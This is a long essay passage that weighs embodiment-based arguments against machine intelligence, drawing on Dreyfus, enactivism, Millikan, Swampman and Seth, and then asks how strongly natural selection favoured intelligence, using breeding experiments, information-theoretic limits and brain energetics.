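There is good evidence for the causal claim. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on ten pairs of kittens raised in the dark. For about three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum, and its movements pulled the other around in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. The walkers learned to judge depth by sight, but the riders stepped onto glass above a deep drop as readily as onto glass above a shallow one. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the riders avoided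 the drop too.

Supporters of the constitutive claim often cite these kittens, but a kitten that has learned to see depth can still see it without moving. The experiment supports the weaker, causal claim that movement trains vision. Of the three claims, this is also the easiest for engineers to accommodate. If one robot learns to judge depth by moving about, its makers can copy the learned settings into a second robot that has never moved.

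Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, rely partly on the causal claim. They point out that infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and that this experience grounds later abstract reasoning. They infer that language models, which learn from text, do not understand concepts as humans do. That may be right. They also doubt that AI will surpass human intelligence, but this does not follow from how infants learn, because a machine could reach the same ability in another way.

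### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the first prominent critic to make the body central to the case against AI. Like Brooks after him, he attacked the symbol system hypothesis proposed by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field. According to *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988), Newell and Simon thought that a brain and a suitably programmed computer differ entirely in structure but are the same kind of symbol-manipulating device at a more abstract level.

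In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus remarked that AI researchers had to explain intelligence without the body, "since at this stage at least the computer clearly hasn't one". He thought they were following a tradition from Plato to Descartes that treated the body as an obstacle to reason.

Dreyfus took his alternative from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. To feel that a cloth is silk, a person moves a hand across it in a certain way and expects a certain kind of response, without checking a list of silk's properties. Someone who can write their name on paper with their fingers can also write it on a blackboard with their whole arm, so the skill can't be a list of commands to particular muscles. Dreyfus (2002) later argued that learning and skilful action can be explained without representations in the mind or brain. As people gain skill, they come to see situations differently,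 as calling for particular responses, in the way that an experienced driver sees a gap in the traffic as one to take.

He made similar observations about problem solving. The New York Review of Books lists several abilities that Dreyfus thought no computer could conceivably imitate, including a dim awareness that some ill-defined factor is relevant, and "zeroing in", in which a problem organises itself around a promising approach. A good chess player notices a weakly defended rook before calculating anything, while chess programs had to work through thousands of continuations. Dreyfus's description of human players was plausible, but how people do something is poor evidence that it can't be done differently. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion by working through far more continuations.

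His argument about relevance is stronger. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past results and its jockey. On a particular day, though, it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Almost any fact could matter, and nobody can check them all. In the 1970s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed storing knowledge in "frames", which describe typical situations such as a birthday party and what normally matters in them. Dreyfus objected that this leads to a regress:

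1. To find the relevant facts, the program needs the right frame.
2. To pick the right frame, it must recognise what situation it is in.
3. To recognise the situation, it must know which of the facts in front of it are relevant.
4. For that it needs another frame, and so on.

Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because they are already in a situation and have needs that make some things stand out. A hungry person doesn't have to work out that the smell of bread is relevant. According to his book's table of contents, the last two chapters of his constructive argument are about the situation and how it depends on human needs.

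This is a good argument against programs that search stored descriptions to find what is relevant, but it is much weaker against artificial neural networks. Training adjusts the strengths of a network's many connections, and the whole input then influences the output at once. The network has no separate step of choosing a frame, so the regress doesn't arise. Dreyfus recognised this, and in 2002 he described simulated neural networks as sharing important structural features with the bodily skill he had in mind.

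By then he saw a different obstacle, which was that a network can generalise from its examples in countless ways, and only some of them seem sensible to people. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in 1988 that to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, a network would have to share human needs and emotions and have a humanlike body that could be injured. But they made an exception for associations that a trainer specifies. Text written by people is full of human judgements about what matters, so a network trained on it might learn what is relevant to a hungry person without being hungry. Dreyfus's arguments don't settle how far this works, which is a question for experiments.

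### From metabolism to mind

A more demanding version of the constitutive claim came from biology. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed an approach they called enactive. In their view, an animal's perceptions guide its actions, its actions change what it perceives, and this loop produces the world the animal deals with. They rejected the idea that a mind builds an internal copy of a world that is already there. Colour was one of their main examples. Pigeons have more kinds of colour receptor than people do, and probably sort surfaces differently. Varela and his colleagues concluded that colours depend on both the surfaces and the animal's way of life, and so are neither ready-made in the world nor invented in the head.

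Varela had already worked with Humberto Maturana on what makes something alive, and their answer was autopoiesis, or self-production. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) describes an autopoietic system as one that continually regenerates its own material components through a network of processes, which also maintains a boundary between the system and its surroundings. In the standard example, a cell, metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. A car factory is not autopoietic because it makes cars but not itself, and a computer does not make itself either.

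In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson used this idea to connect life with mind. He followed a series of steps that Varela had set out:

1. A living thing is an autopoietic system.
2. By producing itself and its boundary, it becomes an individual distinct from its surroundings, which is a self in a minimal sense.
3. Its surroundings are therefore no longer neutral, because some things help it to continue and others threaten it.
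4. It responds to things according to what they mean for its own continuation. Thompson calls this sense-making.
5. Sense-making is the basic form of cognition, and human thought is an elaborate form of it.

Thompson illustrates sense-making with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. A chemist can describe a sugar molecule completely without mentioning food, because sugar is food only for something with a metabolism that can use it. If all meaning begins this way, nothing means anything to a computer, because nothing that happens to a computer matters to it.

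The fourth step needs more than autopoiesis. A cell either goes on producing itself or stops, and the definition doesn't explain why a half-starved cell should do anything while it is still alive. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed this out in 2005 and added a further condition, adaptivity, meaning that the system detects that it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive and changes course. Thompson accepted the addition. But a robot that detects its battery running down and goes to recharge seems to do something similar, without any metabolism. Enactivists reply that the robot's designer chose its goal, whereas a bacterium's goal comes from its own need to keep existing. That difference is real, but it is less clear why it should determine whether the robot can find its way to the charger, or do anything else.

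The fifth step has a different weakness. *Minds in movement* (Barrett and Stout, 2024) describes embodiment as a perspective that recognises a profound continuity between moving about in the world and more abstract cognition. As with Brooks's timetable, even if human thought did grow out of such activity by small stages, it would not follow that every mind must contain that activity.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have argued that claims of this sort often mistake things that affect thinking for parts of it. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy, and their main target is the claim that notebooks and tools can be parts of a mind. In one of their examples, the metal strip in a thermostat expands as the room gets warmer. The strip and the air affect each other, but the expansion of the strip does not extend into the air. In the same way, a brain may exchange signals with a body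 without the body being part of the thinking.

Enactivists can answer that they never argued from coupling alone. They hold that cognition is the activity by which a whole organism regulates its dealings with its surroundings, so the body is part of it. This avoids the fallacy, but an engineer can then agree that machines lack cognition in this sense and ask whether anything engineers plan to build requires it.

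A 1947 study bears on the narrower claim that perceiving requires moving. The anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare, which blocks signals from nerves to muscles, and keep him breathing artificially. He stayed conscious and afterwards accurately described what had happened around him. Perception therefore doesn't require movement at the time. But Smith had been moving for decades before the study, and his metabolism never stopped, so his case does not test Thompson's view.

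The most general reply to the constitutive claim is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Hunger, roughly, is whatever results from a lack of energy and makes a creature look for food. Functionalists can grant that hormones and a gut fill this role in people and still hold that other parts could fill it in a machine. Whether a machine could be hungry then depends largely on how finely one describes the role. If the description includes the exact effects of each hormone on each organ, perhaps only a human body will do. If it is as rough as the one above, very simple machines qualify, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low. Functionalists need a further argument to show which description is right.

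An engineer could also accept the enactive requirement and try to meet it. Seth notes that robots could have real needs for energy and for keeping their structure intact, which would give them a non-biological form of self-regulation, though not autopoiesis. He thinks synthetic biology comes closest to designed autopoiesis, but so far researchers in that field have modified existing cells rather than built new ones from scratch. Thompson's steps are therefore a reason to doubt that existing computers and robots can think, but they do not show that nobody could ever make a system that produces itself. The embodiment argument would have to show this to conclude that no machine can match us.

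### Millikan on function and content

The philosopher Ruth Millikan emphasized history instead. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she began with the functions of organs. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Hearts exist today because pumping, unlike the noise, helped earlier animals survive and breed. A deformed heart that has never pumped still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors can call it defective.

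Millikan wanted to explain how a thought can be false. She looked at what the rest of a frog does with a signal in its brain. The signal makes the frog snap, and snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them. So the signal means that food is there, and it is false when a lead pellet sets it off. If the signal meant whatever normally sets it off, it would mean "fly or pellet", because frogs snap at both, and the frog would never be mistaken.

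She treats honeybees similarly. A returning bee dances, and the angle and length of the dance vary with the direction and distance of nectar. Other bees fly off accordingly. These flights fed earlier hives when the dance matched the nectar's location, so a dance today means there is nectar in a certain place, even if a farmer has just mown the flowers there.

People also have thoughts that no ancestor had, such as thoughts about refrigerators. Millikan explained these with what she called derived functions. A chameleon's skin mechanism has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a patterned sofa, its skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, and that pattern has the function of matching that sofa. In the same way, selection gave people mechanisms for forming and using beliefs, and these mechanisms give new beliefs their content.

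This theory is more permissive about machines than enactivism because it doesn't require flesh or metabolism. But it is also stricter in one way, since it implies that a perfect copy of a human brain could lack any beliefs.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson described such a copy in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman walks home, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, greets them in English and goes on writing philosophy, without anyone noticing a difference.

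Davidson denied that Swampman recognises anyone, since Swampman has never met them. He also could not see how Swampman's words could mean anything, because Swampman never learned them by using them around the things they name. This is a claim about individual learning, not natural selection. Millikan had imagined a similar accidental double in 1984. She allowed that the double might be conscious exactly as the original was, but held that it would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes because it had the wrong evolutionary history.

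Many philosophers find this absurd and conclude that history can't be essential to thought. If Swampman says the kettle is boiling and goes to switch it off, it is hard to believe he has no thoughts about it. Defenders of Millikan answer that her theory is about what beliefs actually are, and that intuitions about such improbable cases are poor evidence against it. They argue that, similarly, a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, however people felt about it. I don't think this reply is fully convincing, because chemists can point to differences in how the other liquid behaves, while Swampman behaves exactly like Davidson.

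By stipulation, Swampman can do everything Davidson could, which matters more to an engineer than whether Swampman has thoughts. An evolved history may determine whether a system has beliefs, but once the physical system exists, its history makes no difference to its performance. The historical claim therefore cannot show that a machine will fail to reach human-level intelligence. It also doesn't show how hard it is to produce such a system without evolution, which is the question the duration argument raises.

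Laboratories have produced something a little like Swampman. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) asks where engineered living things get their properties, given that they have never existed before and have no history of selection. His group makes "xenobots" from frog cells and "anthrobots" from human cells. The human cells come from the windpipe and normally stay in place, but the clusters they form can move. Levin takes such cases to suggest that non-physical patterns help to shape bodies and minds. The movement, at least, has a more ordinary explanation, because windpipe cells have beating hairs that evolved to move mucus and can also propel a free cluster. The clusters show that an organism can do things for which no ancestor was selected, but their cells are the product of billions of years of selection.

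### Whether training is a history

Unlike Swampman, a machine can have a past of its own. Davidson later clarified that he was not ruling out thought in artificial things. To think, Swampman only needs time to interact with the world and acquire a suitable history, and a robot could do the same.

On Millikan's theory, machines can also acquire functions in more than one way. A new tin opener has a function before it has opened any tins, because its maker intended it to open them. Content that a machine got this way would be borrowed from its designer, much as the ink in a book gets its meaning from writers and readers. Critics of AI usually require more than borrowed content.

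Learning may supply more. Millikan counts trial-and-error learning as a kind of selection, since an animal keeps the behaviour that worked. Training a neural network looks similar, since the connections have their present strengths because of how well earlier settings performed. But most training calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, then changes them all slightly in the direction that reduces it. It doesn't try random variants and copy the successful ones, and nothing reproduces. Still, the heart example relied on the heart existing because of what earlier hearts did, and it is hard to see why this should require offspring. The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed a broader theory of function, which requires only that some items persist at the expense of others.

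It is harder to say what the training selected for. The first stage of training a large language model rewards accurate prediction of text. Training keeps a state that helps the model continue "The capital of France is" because the state helps it match what people write, whether or not what they write is true. On Millikan's theory, that state might then be about words rather than France. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued that some models can still have states that are about the world, particularly models trained further by rewarding good answers, because this gives the states a history in which their relation to the world mattered. They also argued that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for having such states.

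If they are right, a few months of training can provide what Millikan requires, and natural selection has no special status. Even if they are wrong, that doesn't make the machine's answers any worse.

### Seth on life and consciousness

The most developed recent case for tying the mind to life is about consciousness. Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He sharply distinguishes consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be a system, from intelligence, which is what the system can do. He writes that his positive arguments apply specifically to consciousness and not to the brain's functions in general.

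Seth starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body, such as blood pressure, and their main purpose is to keep the body within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions are how this regulation feels, which would explain why they are pleasant or unpleasant. Each neuron also has to regulate itself to stay alive, so a living brain has no clean division between software and hardware. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has long held a related view, that consciousness may rest on bodily feelings such as hunger and pain. According to Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he published some of the earliest research on this idea in the early 1990s.

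Functionalists often respond with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems odd that consciousness should vanish along the way. Seth doubts that such parts are possible. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it spreads freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some nerve impulses also seem to protect the neuron from harmful by-products of its own metabolism. Seth draws on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that evolution left the brain's parts entangled in many such ways. This makes an exact replacement unlikely, but it doesn't show that a rougher one would be less intelligent. Engineers who build AI systems are also seldom trying to copy neurons.

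Seth also argues that simulating something is generally different from producing it, since nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain. A contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, answers that a simulated calculator does add. Seth would agree, because adding is a computation. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like adding or more like rain, and neither example can settle that. Intelligence is an easier case, because Seth accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as intelligent, and that computers do play a version of chess. He raises the possibility that some forms of biological intelligence can never be adequately simulated, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

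Other critics question Seth's emphasis on life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt any firm limit on what can be conscious. Seth allows for living systems that are not based on carbon and calls his case "not watertight".

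### Broader claims about thinking

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, similarly separates ability from life. She mainly wants to explain why people sense a mind in a chatbot even when they believe it has none. Until recently, she argues, everything that could hold a fluent conversation was a living body that could be hungry or hurt, so human brains treat fluency as a sign of such a body. She says language models lack self-maintenance, vulnerability and continuity over time, but can make things happen and solve problems in pursuit of a goal. She contrasts them with a tiny worm that generates its own goals but has very little intelligence. If her classification is correct, something can be highly competent without being alive, but it is a conceptual classification and she reports no new measurements.

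The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) contrasts the functional sense of "intelligence" used in AI, where only the output counts, with a broader human faculty that belongs to the whole person. On this view, human beings are essentially embodied, and spirit and matter form a single nature in them. People learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and no device that works only with data can do the same. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think. Its argument is partly the causal claim about experience and partly constitutive. A better robot body would not satisfy the constitutive part, because the Vatican attributes the intellect's higher powers to the soul. People who do not share that belief have little reason to accept the conclusion, and even those who accept it can still expect machines to match people at a very wide range of tasks.

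The philosopher Anna Ciaunica (2025), in *From cells to selves*, an essay in the magazine *Aeon*, tries to connect living and thinking more directly. The main steps of her argument appear in passages reproduced on the personal website hsu.cy (2025). She argues that cells were keeping themselves alive long before there were brains, and that because the whole body works to preserve itself, every experience belongs to a body with a stake in its own survival. She also holds that "one can experience without thinking, but one cannot think without experiencing". She gives the immune system a special role, working with the nervous system to build the self.

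The argument depends mostly on the quoted sentence, which is true by definition if "thinking" means conscious thinking, but then leaves open what an unconscious machine can do. If "thinking" means planning a journey or proving a theorem, the sentence assumes the point in dispute. It is also doubtful that thought requires an immune system. David Vetter, an American boy born in 1971 without a working adaptive immune system, lived in sterile enclosures until he was twelve, and he learned to talk, read and do schoolwork. Ciaunica could reply that Vetter still had other immune defences, including the immune cells of the brain, but those might be causes of healthy thinking without being part of it.

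In *Why a truly humanoid AI may not be possible*, the columnist Paul Budde applies her essay to AI. He infers that a machine with humanlike consciousness, emotions and moral agency may be biologically impossible, since it would need metabolism, development and a history of dependence on another body. He still expects that AI could become "an extraordinary problem-solver with no biological limitations".

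## From 1995: how far natural selection favours intelligence

A brain uses a great deal of food and takes a long time to grow, so natural selection favours a larger one only when the extra intelligence leads to enough extra descendants to make up for the added food and time. The duration argument depends on how often that happened. Only if selection favoured intelligence for much of evolutionary history does the long time it took to evolve suggest that good designs are hard to find.

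### The breeder's equation

Breeders of plants and animals predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the amount by which the parents' average exceeds the whole population's. Heritability is the fraction of that advantage that parents pass on to their offspring. It is less than 1 when some parents owe their high scores to good food or luck. The response is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

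Suppose mice average 100 points on a maze test, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a heritability of 0.3. A breeder mates only the top-scoring quarter, who average about 112.7. The selection differential is 12.7 points, and the next generation averages about 3.8 points more than the last (0.3 × 12.7).

In the wild, where nobody chooses parents by their maze scores, the selection differential is the correlation between score and fitness, multiplied by the standard deviation of each (with fitness measured relative to the average). If the correlation is 0.05 and relative fitness has a standard deviation of 0.5, the differential is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 points. The response is 0.075 points a generation, a fiftieth of what the breeder gets, because how well wild mice survive and reproduce depends mostly on other things, such as resistance to disease.

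Even this pace is quick by geological standards. If heritable variation did not run out, the mice would gain one standard deviation in about 130 generations and 75 standard deviations in 10,000. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, note that laboratory experiments have demonstrated heritable variation in learning in fruit flies.

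Weak but steady selection therefore cannot explain the plateau of about 350 million years that Moravec reported in amphibian and reptile brains. Either improvements stopped arising, or the disadvantages of a larger brain cancelled its benefits and kept the selection differential near zero.

### Bits per generation

Information theory gives another way to measure how much selection can do in one generation. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, imagines two parents with 16 children, only two of whom breed. Each bit of selection halves the possibilities, so going from 16 to two takes three bits.

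In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first derived in 1995. He counts the design information that shows up in a species' traits. A species with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit if it evolves to have only blue-eyed members. If each pair has N offspring, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits a generation, which is one bit for families of four. This gain is divided among the brain, the immune system, the limbs and everything else.

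MacKay (2002), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, found a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome is a row of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. If children differ from their parents only by mutation, the species gains up to about one bit a generation. Most mutations to an already good genome are harmful, so children are on average less fit than their parents, and much of the selection only offsets this decline.

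Sex shuffles the parents' bits without lowering average fitness. For a genome of G bits, the children's fitness has a spread of about √G, and removing the less fit half raises the average by about that much. For a genome of 100 million bits, the gain could be around 10,000 bits a generation. For a genome of 1,000 bits, half of them right at the start, MacKay's formulas give about 80 generations to get every bit right with sex and about 2,000 without.

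MacKay also applied the limits to the 400,000 generations he allowed for human evolution since the split from other apes. A limit of one bit per generation permits 400,000 bits of difference, and the limit for sexual reproduction permits between 40 million and 4 billion. He put the actual difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes at about 700 million bits. But he acknowledged that many of those differences may not affect fitness, so the comparison cannot show which limit is right.

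Worden calls MacKay's assumption that fitness is a sum absurd. A cell needs a whole chain of enzymes, and if one fails, the others are useless, so fitness is at least a product. That change alone would not affect MacKay's result, because his model uses fitness only to rank individuals, and a product ranks them in the same order as a sum if every bad gene cuts fitness by the same percentage. The gain does shrink when a gene is useful only alongside certain others, which also creates local optima. MacKay accepted that shuffling genes might then lower the children's average fitness.

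In Worden's example, a 40-bit improvement spreads in ten stages of about 130 generations each, a rate of 0.03 bits a generation. He runs the stages one after another, but sexual reproduction helps mainly by letting separate improvements spread at the same time. The example is therefore persuasive only where each stage depends on the one before.

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general bound of k × N × C bits gained per generation, where N is the population size, C measures how much relative fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 where selection acts on both parents. A sexual population of 10,000 with C = 0.01 could gain at most 200 bits a generation, though it might gain far less. Hledík and colleagues attribute the stricter limits to models that left out chance. Strong selection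 on a gene is inefficient because much of it makes a variant spread faster without making it more likely to take over. Weak selection on many genes gains more information for the same variation in fitness. In *The “New Synthesis”*, Nick Barton adds that arbitrary interactions between genes reduce this efficiency. One bit a generation is thus probably too low a limit for traits that depend on many genes, while MacKay's figure is based on more favourable conditions than real genomes offer.

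If Worden is right, the design of a brain contains little information. He allows it a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, which makes 10 million bits, a hundredth of the storage Turing wanted for his machine. That would support Turing's hope for a short program, but a short design can still be hard to find. Dawkins's phrase about the weasel contains only about 133 bits, yet random typing would almost never produce it.

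Worden also infers that people share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates, because the rapid enlargement of the human brain took less than 1 per cent of the time that animals have had brains. This inference is less secure, because a speed limit sets only the most that evolution could add in each period, and the ratio of two maximums need not equal the ratio of what it actually added.

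### What a brain costs

An adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. According to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, brain tissue needs about 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle. The human brain is also three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans and chimpanzees have the same metabolic rate, so humans must save energy elsewhere.

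In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that the energy saving came from the gut, an idea known as the expensive-tissue hypothesis. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and it is smaller in people than expected for a primate of their size. With a richer diet, a smaller gut would have been enough.

Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested Aiello and Wheeler's hypothesis on 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. They compared the weights of brains and other organs, after adjusting for fat-free body mass, and found no tendency for larger brains to go with smaller guts. The usual trade-off in mammals is between brains and fat reserves, as Potts (2011) noted in a commentary, *Big brains explained*. People are unusual in having both large brains and large fat reserves. In National Geographic's *Did humans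 trade guts for brains*, the team suggests that our ancestors also saved energy by growing slowly and by walking on two legs, which takes less effort than climbing or knuckle-walking. The study weakens the hypothesis as a rule for mammals, but primates, or people alone, could still be an exception.

Feeding time can also limit brain size. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that great apes have small brains for their body size because they have limited hours to feed and raw food provides few calories. An ape that spends most of the day eating cannot support both a huge body and many more neurons.

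Large brains also slow breeding. *The Expensive Brain* reports that mammals with relatively large brains have fewer young per year. Larger brains go with slower maturation in species that bear a single, well-developed infant, and with smaller litters in species that bear helpless young. Some carnivores avoid this slowdown because other group members help feed the young.

A brainier line of animals can leave more surviving young per parent and still grow more slowly than its rivals if it takes longer to reproduce. Suppose one line multiplies by 1.2 every ten years, and a brainier line multiplies by 1.3 every fifteen years. After thirty years the first has grown by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.73, and the second by 1.3², or 1.69.

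### Breeding flies and guppies

Breeding experiments can separate the effects of a brain from those of diet, climate and ancestry more easily than comparisons between species can. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies sample an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later the flies chose where to lay eggs on fresh jellies without quinine, and the researchers raised the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter flavour between generations, so a fixed preference for one flavour did not help. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies clearly remembered which flavour to avoid.

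In 2003 Mery and Kawecki raised larvae from the high-learning lines and from unselected lines alongside competitors from another strain. When food was short, the high-learning larvae consistently did worse than the unselected ones. The larvae had no flavours to learn at the time, so the disadvantage apparently came from having the ability to learn, not from using it.

The trade-off also appears when researchers select for long life. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40 per cent less well when young. But the trade-off is not the same for every animal. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that parasitic wasps from fast-learning lines lived as long as others and laid as many eggs. Their learning declined over the generations once selection stopped, which suggests that it had some small disadvantage.

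Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected for brain size itself, in guppies. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes the design:

- The team began with three groups of 75 pairs. Researchers could weigh a brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first.
- They ranked the pairs by brain weight relative to body length. The offspring of roughly the top quarter founded a large-brained line in each group, and the offspring of the bottom quarter a small-brained line.
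- They repeated this in the next generation.

After two generations, the two kinds of line differed in relative brain size by about 9 per cent. Large-brained females were better at learning which number of symbols marked the food, while males showed no clear difference. The large-brained fish had smaller guts, about 20 per cent smaller in males and 8 per cent in females, and their first broods had about 19 per cent fewer young. Something like Aiello and Wheeler's trade-off exists, at least in guppies. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the result to other species and wanted to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

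The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the experiment had linked larger brains to better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In later work on the same lines of fish, the difference had reached 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in the number of neurons by the fifth generation, but the results for learning and survival were mixed. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* bases the conclusion in its title on tests that repeatedly switched which choice earned a reward. Larger brains helped females survive among predators but made no difference to males, according to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. Selecting for brain size therefore only roughly selects for intelligence, even in one species of fish.

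The experiments show that selection can change brains quickly when someone applies it consistently. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* attributes the guppies' quick response to genetic differences already present in the population. But breeders could not keep up that pace for long without new mutations.

### Brainless lineages and hominins

Many lineages have never evolved much intelligence. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that cyanobacteria have lasted around three billion years and horseshoe crabs over 450 million, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Biologists who study mass extinctions attribute survival to small bodies, varied diets or burrowing, and do not mention large brains. Klotz also cites a 2016 study by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that larger-brained mammals face a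 greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. He concludes that the survival value of general intelligence is unproven and may be negative, particularly since people have invented several ways to destroy themselves.

The comparison of ages is lopsided because it sets one species against whole groups of species. It also measures how long lineages last, whereas natural selection works mainly through differences between individuals in the same population. Klotz accepts that what helps individuals may not help their lineage last, and cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given period. A trait can spread in every generation and still make the species more vulnerable to extinction. His examples better support the more modest conclusion that, in many ways of life, the benefits of intelligence never outweigh its drawbacks. There are about 200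 times as many insect species as mammal species, and each insect has fewer than a million neurons.

Hominins, the human branch of the apes, are the main evidence on the other side. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) reports that the brain has tripled in size since the australopithecines, early hominins of about two to four million years ago. It is now almost six times as large as expected for a mammal of human size. In the paper's model of the energy budget, a human-sized brain evolves when about 60 per cent of the challenges come from the environment, 30 per cent from cooperation and 10 per cent from competition between groups.

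The speed of this growth does not by itself show that selection for intelligence was strong, though many people infer that it was. If the large and small lines of guppies each moved half of the 9 per cent, the large-brained fish gained a little over 2 per cent a generation, enough to triple brain size in about 50 generations. Hominin brains took perhaps three million years, or 120,000 generations, to triple, which required an average gain of less than 0.001 per cent a generation. Selection may still have been strong for short periods and absent for long ones.

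The brain's demands on the body are better evidence. It uses a fifth of the body's resting energy and delays breeding by years, so it would have shrunk unless it brought large benefits. Intelligence is the obvious candidate, so it was probably very useful to hominins for much of that time. If so, natural selection came much closer to optimising for intelligence in hominins than in horseshoe crabs, and how far it is true that "evolution never aimed at intelligence" depends on the lineage and the period.

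*How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, by Isler and van Schaik, complicates this by raising the possibility that, if cleverness is useful to nearly all primates, the differences between their brains may depend mostly on which species could avoid the drawbacks of larger ones. Selection would then have favoured intelligence quite widely, and very intelligent animals would be rare more because of a shortage of food and time than a shortage of good designs. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom include such drawbacks among the reasons why evolution was inefficient at producing intelligence. Computers also need energy, but they don't have to get it by digesting food, and they don't have to raise young.

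### Whether selection optimises anything

Some biologists object to describing evolution as any kind of optimiser. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known case in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left between rounded arches when a dome rests on them. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these by-products of the arches so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided organisms into separate traits, assumed that selection had optimised each one and, when one explanation failed, invented another. Traits can also spread by chance, or accompany other traits because of how embryos develop.

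The human brain might be partly a by-product. In 2024 Mauricio González-Forero published a model of hominin growth and evolution in which brains expand to human size without direct selection for brain size. Selection instead favours more ovarian follicles being ready late in development, and the same genetic changes enlarge the brain. Brains reach human size this way only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture, so thinking still has a role. If the model is right, the large brain's disadvantages are weaker evidence of selection for intelligence than they seem, because fertility could have provided part of the benefit that outweighed them.

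Another objection is that selection has no fixed quantity to maximise, because an organism's fitness depends on what its rivals do. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light, but once they have all grown taller, each has grown more wood for the same light. Competition among clever apes could work the same way, continually favouring those slightly cleverer than the rest even if the species as a whole gained nothing. In that case, the lack of a fixed quantity to maximise would not stop selection from increasing intelligence, and might prolong the increase.

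John Maynard Smith reasonably defended optimisation models in 1978, arguing that biologists use them to test specific ideas about which pressures and constraints shaped a trait, not whether organisms are perfect. Hledík and colleagues note that a mathematical quantity called free fitness rises over time under some assumptions. It combines average fitness with a penalty for how far selection has moved the population from what chance would produce, and does not include intelligence.

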